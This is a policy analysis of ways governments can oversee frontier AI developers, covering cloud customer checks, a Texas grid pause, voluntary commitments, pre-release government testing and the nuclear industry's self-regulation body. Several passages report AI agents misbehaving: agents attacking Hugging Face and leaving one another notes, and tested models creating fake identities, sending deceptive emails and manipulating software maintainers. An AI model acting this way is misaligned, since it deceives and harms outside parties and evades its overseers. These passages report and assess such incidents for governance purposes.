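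On 30 November, when the Chip Security Act was close to agreement, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. The bargaining model would predict this when p is high. The announcement is also a reason to be sceptical if a gatekeeper says a duty is impossible at a time when no law looks likely.

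### Customer checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must do before opening an account. The proposal appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, they would also have had to verify the identity of people who own at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it.

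The proposal would also have required a provider to report a foreign customer's identity and training run if the customer was going to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could have restricted access for particular foreign customers, or for whole countries where misuse was common. Providers with good security programmes could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

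Companies objected to the cost and warned that customers would move to foreign clouds, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The trade association SIIA (2024) also objected that the proposed reports conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits providers from disclosing customers' records without legal process unless an exception applies. A government that wants cloud providers to report on customers would do well to settle this question in a statute.

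The proposal never became a binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still lists it as proposed under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The duty to report AI training lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, but the identity checks rested on a separate order from January 2021.

Even if it had been in force, the rule would have given the government no information about OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covered only foreign customers. The November 2026 rule has the same limit. Both rules are meant to identify who is using the computing power, and don't require American developers to say whether they have tested their models.

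In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose giving cloud providers a larger role, which could also cover domestic developers. Providers would protect models against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers say about their computing, and help enforce the law by limiting or withdrawing service. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, relied mainly on record-keeping. Heim and colleagues argue that providers already have most of the information they need to tell what type of job a customer is running and how much computation it uses, without reading the customer's code or data.

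### What a provider could learn from a training run

A rough calculation shows what this information is worth. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and the run achieves 40% of that on average. The time needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

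With 30,000 chips, the run takes about 96 days and costs about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. No provider could overlook an order of that size from a new customer. The same run would take more than ten years on the 760 chips that the November export rule allows, so the rule applies to rentals far too small to train a frontier model from scratch.

The provider knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but it has to measure or estimate how much of their capacity was used. The same rental produces 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% use, which is below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 50%, which is above it. A law could avoid arguments about this by requiring providers to report any rental above a set number of chip-days and leaving the developer to show how much of it was used for training.

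It is harder to distinguish training from other work. The 30,000 chips in the example are less than 2% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025, so OpenAI could reassign chips that had been serving users to such a run without placing a new order. A provider can see differences in usage patterns from outside. Training a model from scratch tends to keep thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while demand from users rises and falls during the day.

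Developers now get much of a model's ability from work after this initial training, and some of that work makes the patterns harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring system marks the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. Producing the attempts looks much like serving users. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, or by giving it better tools, with little or no further training. SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold, but a provider that hosts only part of a developer's work cannot calculate the total.

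Cloud providers also cannot observe what developers do in data centres the developers own. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, account for about 48% of the five leading companies' capacity in Epoch AI's estimates. Google, Meta and xAI account for the rest, and in their case the provider and the developer are mostly part of the same company. A law could still require the data-centre business to report on the laboratory, but the government would then be relying on the company to report on itself.

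Computing records do not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or whether its developer tested for that. Cloud providers learn little about what customers do with their services unless they look at the customers' content. In September 2025, after a newspaper investigation, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit over the surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said its own review had used business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A government can expect a cloud provider to report that a large training run took place, but it will need an auditor or a public testing institute to find out whether the resulting model is safe.

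### Texas and connection to the grid

Data centres need so much electricity that a grid operator can delay them by refusing to connect them. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and paused new connections until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

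The pause got information from companies that had ignored an earlier request. State regulators had asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once companies had to answer to get a connection, the response rate reached 95%, even though the new survey had more than 250 questions. ERCOT then asked the same companies to let it publish their individual answers, but they could refuse. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they were willing.

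The two surveys covered different groups, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but that difference cannot explain much of the rise from 7% to 95%. Delay is also expensive. If a developer had already bought a 100,000-chip cluster for $4 billion and expected it to last five years, each idle month would waste about $67 million, and four months would waste about $270 million, far more than California's maximum fine for a violation. The real cost will often be much lower, because many of the projects in the queue had probably bought no chips, and the chair of the state's utility commission has said that much of the requested load will never arrive.

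The audit covered each project's finances, power, water, ownership and effect on its neighbours, all of which a utility regulator has the legal authority and staff to judge. It did not cover the safety of AI models. The regulator would need a new law, and probably help from another agency, to ask what a developer plans to train.

The pause also had gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that about 50 counties lie outside ERCOT's region and that the order may not cover sites that generate all their own power. The pause applied to pending connections, so it did not affect models running in existing data centres. Part of it applied only to sites of 75 megawatts or more, but the 30,000 chips in the training example would need about 39 to 54 megawatts, at 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts a chip.

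Political timing makes the lever harder to control. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed in mid-November, before ERCOT had published its findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a planned $24 billion data centre. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

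The contract that each large customer signs with its utility may offer more lasting influence. Texas has proposed a standard version that would require disclosure of water and energy use, allow audits, and let ERCOT reassign a customer's capacity in certain circumstances. These terms would continue to bind a data centre after it is connected. The contract would be a practical place for a state legislature to add a safety condition, such as proof that an AI developer using the site has an independent auditor, though developers could still build in states without such a condition.

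### Gatekeepers with a stake in the outcome

Kraakman's second condition for legal intervention is that gatekeepers have too little reason to act on their own. In frontier AI, many have reasons not to act, because they profit from a developer's growth as both sellers and shareholders. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google has invested billions as well. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

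Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud provider owns 10% of a developer worth $900 billion, and that reporting a safety breach would lower the developer's value by 5%. Reporting the breach would cost the provider $4.5 billion on its shares alone. A fine of a few million dollars for staying silent would make little difference to its decision.

Providers' interests can also conflict with their customers', because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX develop models that compete with those of their customers. A provider that inspects a rival's training run could learn how large the rival's next model is and when it may be ready. Heim and colleagues treat customers' confidentiality as one of the main difficulties with their scheme, and competition makes it worse.

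A cloud provider is poorly placed to hold a developer back when it also invests in the developer and wants to use its models. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main cloud provider, and it wanted GPT-4 for its search engine. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models, but the New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

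A government can reduce these conflicts by giving gatekeepers as little discretion as possible. The law should specify which rentals a provider must report, require the reports to go to a public agency, and bar the provider's own AI laboratory from seeing them. The same reporting duty should apply when that laboratory uses the provider's data centres. An agency, rather than the provider, should decide whether to suspend a customer, because a provider that competes with the customer could use safety as a pretext, and one that has invested in the customer could ignore safety problems.

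### What the controls have achieved

There is reasonable evidence that chip controls constrain Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but his remark is consistent with Chinese companies' efforts to rent computing capacity abroad. US senators recently cited estimates that the most capable Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

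That gap isn't a reliable measure of the controls' effect, because Chinese developers also earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic and might have been behind even with unlimited access to chips. Enforcement has also been uneven. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025, but only after the Commerce Department opened an investigation and asked for its records. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The controls probably make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting off their access.

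Gatekeepers can also pass a restriction on to their customers. Shortly before the November rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This suggests that a supplier under pressure will set conditions for businesses the government does not deal with directly. But the condition was about nationality, which is much easier to check than whether a developer has tested a model properly.

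There is no clear public case of a supplier making a domestic developer adopt a safety practice because a government wanted it. Hegseth tried to turn the military's suppliers against Anthropic, but he wanted to remove restrictions on Claude. Nvidia signed the Accord but has not announced that it will refuse chips to developers that fall short of it. Officials can therefore infer little from the success of export controls about whether suppliers could enforce safety rules at home.

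The most promising design would require gatekeepers only to check a document. A law could forbid cloud providers from renting more than a set number of chip-days to a developer that lacks a current certificate from an independent auditor. The provider would not need to understand the model, and the check would cost almost nothing. Developers with their own data centres would need the same certificate to run them. A legislature would have to pass this law, and someone would have to set the standard that auditors apply.

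Most governments could not impose such a law on the leading developers, because the companies and much of their hardware are in the United States. On 20 November President Trump said that the US was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and threatened large penalties, although he gave no details and had not briefed his own officials. If he carries this out, more of the hardware will be under US jurisdiction, and other governments will have fewer data centres to set conditions on.

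## Obtaining voluntary commitments and early access to models

A government that has no law, contract or supplier to work through can still ask developers for voluntary commitments. Since 2023 leading developers have made public commitments at the White House, in Seoul and in Paris, and several helped to write the principles that King Charles III launched in December 2026. Some also let government scientists test models before release. Governments can obtain commitments quickly and without a vote, but the wording fits almost any conduct, so officials later struggle to tell whether a developer kept its word.

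### Drafting a promise that officials can check

An official can check a commitment if its text includes:

- a named duty, meaning something that outsiders can tell the developer has or hasn't done
- a date
- evidence that the developer will publish or hand over
- a checker who does not work for the developer
- a consequence for missing the date or failing the check

A developer might offer to "invest in rigorous outside testing" of its most capable models, but it could keep that promise with very little testing. An official could propose a more specific commitment, under which the developer would give a public testing institute access to each new flagship model at least 30 days before release, starting on 1 March 2027. Within a week of each release, the developer would publish the dates of access and the version it supplied, and the institute would confirm or correct the statement. If the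 developer skipped the test, the government would announce the breach and drop the company from its programme for sharing warnings about cyber attacks.

The developer may refuse the tighter version, and its objections help officials estimate k, the share of a pledge it will keep. A developer that means to keep its promise loses fairly little by accepting a date and a checker, so resistance to them suggests a low k. But a company may also resist because it is worried about trade secrets or lawsuits.

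The consequence for breaking a commitment is the hardest part to write, because no statute backs a voluntary promise. The government has to withhold something it already controls, such as access to threat warnings or a seat on an advisory committee. It should state the consequence before anyone signs and apply it to every signatory. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the danger of officials inventing penalties during a disagreement.

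### How five commitments compare

| Commitment | Named duty | Date | Evidence | Checker | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, July 2023 | Partly: test models before release, alongside vaguer promises of effort | No | Partly: public reports on major new models | No | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes: publish a safety framework | Yes: February 2025 | Yes: the framework itself | No | No |
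| The Accord, September 2026 | Partly: four layers of control, with few details | Not at signing, added on 3 December | No duty to publish audits | Partly: an auditor the company chooses | No |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Partly: allow independent tests, disclose risks, be able to interrupt models | No | Yes: non-sensitive test results in a public repository | Partly: qualified independent experts | No |
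| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the five specifies a consequence for breaking it. In 2023, companies made eight promises at the White House, several of which committed them to making an effort, such as prioritizing research on AI's risks to society. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, so the promises had no deadlines.

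The Seoul commitments were better drafted. Sixteen companies promised that before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks explaining the level at which they would consider risks intolerable and how they would stay below it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such frameworks, so the promise changed little for them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first within about a week of the summit, and xAI produced a draft. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Several other signatories had published nothing by then and faced no penalty.

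Governments also missed a deadline of their own at the Paris summit. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to use the summit to define thresholds of risk that would require an international response, but they did not do so. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Britain declined to sign the final declaration because it found too little substance in it. The Deccan Herald opinion column *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* argued that the summit should have turned the earlier pledges into a requirement to test models before release and share the results.

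French president Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris call, a separate document, on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyber attacks, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and loss of control. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they also agreed to publish test results in standard formats, leaving out sensitive material. Governments also committed to secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, among other duties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or sanctions.

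Limited participation is the call's other weakness. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies as the first signatories. Only two of the five leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are among them. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had signed the Accord, which does not commit them to publishing test results. They may have preferred its looser text or been reluctant to join an international declaration that their own government had not signed.

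The Dumfries House Principles fail all five tests because they were drafted for a different purpose. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the confidential drafting discussions, presents them as values against which people can judge their choices, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the ten principles include the view that AI is an essential engine of human progress and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". No official could establish that a company had broken them. At the launch, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to turn the principles into practice, which would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. A government that wanted a checkable version could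 start with that accountability.

### The Accord's four layers and first deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the people who signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. President Trump signed it as well. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

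- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

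Banks and other regulated businesses have long used the same arrangement, in which managers run the controls, other people test them, and directors hear the results. But banks usually also have a regulator that sets standards and can punish them. The National Law Review explains that the Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The Accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company may see the result. The company picks and pays the auditor. If the auditor finds a serious danger, the board committee can hear the report, order some fixes and let the release go ahead without the company breaking its promise.

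State law may close some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring notes that new California laws create a process to validate AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits. A federal official could ask signatories to choose an auditor that California has validated, which would improve the third layer without an act of Congress.

The Accord had no dates for nine weeks. On 3 December 2026, the administration and the six companies agreed on some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. The right-hand column below lists what an official could ask to see.

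| Due | What the companies agreed to do | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Its head, its size and whom it reports to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The contract, with the scope of the audit and the auditor's access to models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The announcement |
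| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The dated text of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance | The agenda and a list of decisions |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, but their order creates problems. Each company hires its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor may therefore help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work. The board committee's first review is due on the same day as the standards, so it can probably confirm only that the parts exist. Two of the promises are also weaker than they look. A company can announce a process on 31 December before any new control is operating, and a company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting can let it slip to March without breaking its commitment.

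Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies still face no penalty for missing a date. But the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations to the president are due just after the second deadline, so the Force could use them to list which companies met each date and to recommend codifying whatever was left undone. If it told the companies this before 31 December, missing the Accord's deadlines would carry a modest consequence.

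### Did the Accord change what companies do?

The main argument for the Accord is its flexibility. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that an auditor can find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt, and that companies can choose an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Detailed technical rules might be out of date within a year, whereas a duty to have working controls and get them tested would still apply if the technology changed. This is a good argument for general duties but a weaker one for making them voluntary, because a statute could impose the same four layers and leave the technical details just as open.

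Supporters can also point to how widely the Accord was signed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling it a "significant positive step" that the leader of every major American laboratory had made the commitment. His company, Meta, had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The Accord requires much less, so Meta's signature is evidence that an undemanding agreement can attract a reluctant company, but not that the company would accept a stricter one.

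Critics reply that the signatories had already done much of this. Many developers already had internal safety teams, and *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had previously committed to independent evaluators. The government therefore gained little on audits from those two companies. It may have gained more from signatories that had made no such promise, and the board committee could be new for some of them. To measure the difference, an official would need a record of each company's practices on 28 September 2026, and anyone negotiating the next pledge should collect such a record first.

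The administration seems to have changed its position more than the leading developers did. According to Eastland, the industry had been asking for independent assessors, while Trump's officials distrusted the groups best able to do the work. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The president endorsed outside auditors five weeks before the midterm elections, with more than seven in ten voters telling Quinnipiac University pollsters that they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. On this account, the companies persuaded the government to support a practice that some of them already wanted.

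Cato criticizes the Accord for setting duties for companies but none for the government. A company can't tell whether a good audit would protect it from legal action, or whether officials might respond to a bad one with measures as drastic as export controls. Companies outside the six had no say in standards that may later apply to them.

### How a promise can become evidence of reasonable care

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force in a negligence lawsuit, because courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same business do. In the Accord, six of the industry's leading companies stated in writing which precautions matter. They wrote that "implementing these controls and audits is critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires it.

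Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down, and that the agent's developer never hired an external auditor. The hospital's lawyers could quote that sentence and show that competitors had bought such audits, so the precaution was available and affordable. They would still have to prove that an audit would probably have caught the flaw. Their argument would be stronger if the developer had signed the Accord. If it hadn't, they could argue that external auditing had become an industry custom, which Cato thinks is possible but slow, because a court would have to accept the custom first. The line on foreseeable harms in the Dumfries House Principles could also help the hospital, but less, because it mentions only "a proportionate responsibility", as The National quotes it, and the two sides would argue about what was proportionate.

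Following the custom would not guarantee a defence. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable after its tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. If every signatory of the Accord bought a superficial audit, a court could find all of them careless.

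An audit report that lists a serious flaw is strong evidence against a developer that ignored it, so a developer has reason to fix what the auditor finds. But it also has reason to keep the audit narrow, ask for the findings orally, or stick to the cautious wording that protects it from the Federal Trade Commission. An official can counter this by specifying a written report and a minimum scope in the commitment.

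### What developers hand over for testing

Pre-release testing gives a government its own information about a model, which a developer's promise can't provide. Two public bodies do much of this testing: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

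A developer normally gives testers a connection through which they can send requests and read the answers, so it doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model. It may also supply documents that explain how the model's safeguards work, and a version with some safeguards removed so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past them. The testers can then measure the model's dangerous abilities separately from the strength of its protections. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development, and tried to defeat Claude's safeguards.

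The developer decides whether to release the model. Neither institute is a regulator or can block a release. AISI also does not certify models as safe. Their influence depends on the developer caring about the findings or fearing government action if it ignores them.

### The June 2026 order on examining models before release

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a new channel for early access to models, under the national security agencies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. The main change was the length of the review. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to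 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final order allows 30.

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
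3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Every step is optional for the developer, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not meet the threshold.

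Officials had until 1 August to design the framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, based on people familiar with the meeting and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though one of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and the company's own employees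 may have only limited access.

Officials learn more about what the public will use by testing a nearly finished model than by testing an early version. But late testing leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem, and by then the developer has probably planned the launch. It can also miss dangers inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July relied partly on an unreleased model, and OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour back to early May, when agents began leaving one another notes. To address this, an agreement could give the government a brief look at an early version as well as the full 30 days at the end.

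Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. They are arguably the models that most need testing before release, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Their developers don't necessarily welcome the exclusion, and some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text contradicts his claim, but the administration's conduct gives it some support. A developer deciding in August whether to volunteer its next model would have remembered June's export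 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The framework may therefore have a credible threat behind it that the order doesn't mention.

Outsiders can't tell how well the framework has worked, because the benchmark is classified and the terms are private. They can learn which models the government examined, and what it found, only if a company or an official discloses a review. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the process, "where it can be seen and questioned". Even without that change, the government could publish the name of each model it reviewed and the dates of the review without revealing anything about how to misuse the model.

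### Whether testing has changed a release

The best public evidence about government testing in 2026 comes from AISI's July cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. AISI said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. It had given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters, so the results are a poor guide to how often the public versions would do the same.

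These findings led AISI to begin building new network controls and real-time monitoring, but there is no good evidence that they changed the release of either model. The American restriction on Mythos 5 came in June, before these tests, so the tests can't explain it. That restriction, imposed under a compulsory power, is the clearest case in 2026 of a government changing who could use a frontier model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the evidence shows only that testing happened and what the model did.

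Earlier tests did lead to repairs, according to the companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found ways around its safeguards, and that one discovery led it to restructure them. Both companies wanted to present the partnership well, but the repairs they described were specific. Neither said that a finding had delayed a launch. Developers seem willing to let government testers improve a product's protections, which requires little sacrifice, but there is much less evidence that they will delay a launch.

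A government that wants its tests to affect releases can ask for written answers as well as access. The agreement could require the developer to respond to each serious finding before launch, stating what it had fixed and why it considered any remaining risk acceptable. The institute would then publish whether it had received those answers before the model went on sale, without disclosing the flaws. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but customers, investors and courts would know if it had done so despite a warning. The agreement should also specify how the testers will contain the model and who pays if it escapes, since the July tests reached real people.

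## What industry safety bodies in other sectors have achieved

Nuclear power companies, chemical makers and stockbrokers have policed their own industries for decades. Their experience is a useful guide to what a safety body for AI developers might achieve, but the evidence is uneven. Chemicals is the only one of the three industries where researchers could compare members of the industry's program with similar companies that had not joined.

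### Nuclear power and inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit with a board of senior industry executives.

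*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, although no law requires them to join. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the best-known account of why the utilities cooperated, explains that an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so each had a stake in how the others ran their reactors.

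The utilities also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made the utilities one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho more cautiously reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

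The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described its inspections. A team of about 20 visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. They watched operators work through simulator exercises and looked at how the plant learned from its mistakes.

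INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president told the utilities' chief executives every site's grade in a private meeting. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, which may have made plants more candid but left outsiders unable to check its judgement.

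According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research group, some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it. INPO can't fine a company, but it can take its complaints to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has the legal power that INPO lacks. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had by then twice voluntarily given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

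At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from the industry's safety body, INPO, had little effect until the federal regulator, the NRC, stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant for years. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

### What the reactor safety figures can prove

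American reactors have run much better since INPO began. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the early 2000s it did so less than once. Over the same period, plants' output rose from about 56% of their maximum to about 90%.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but a lot else changed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements on equipment and training. Operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s, and some poor performers closed. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners more reason to avoid interruptions. There were no similar plants outside INPO that researchers could use to separate its effect from these changes. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to it, but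 any such model depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO.

The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks. About 100 reactors running for 46 years makes 4,600 reactor-years. By a common statistical rule, the highest meltdown rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 4,600 reactor-years. That is roughly one in 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 16 years for today's fleet of about 94 reactors.

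There has also been at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant and had missed the damage.

INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, defends this by pointing to the industry's own safety culture.

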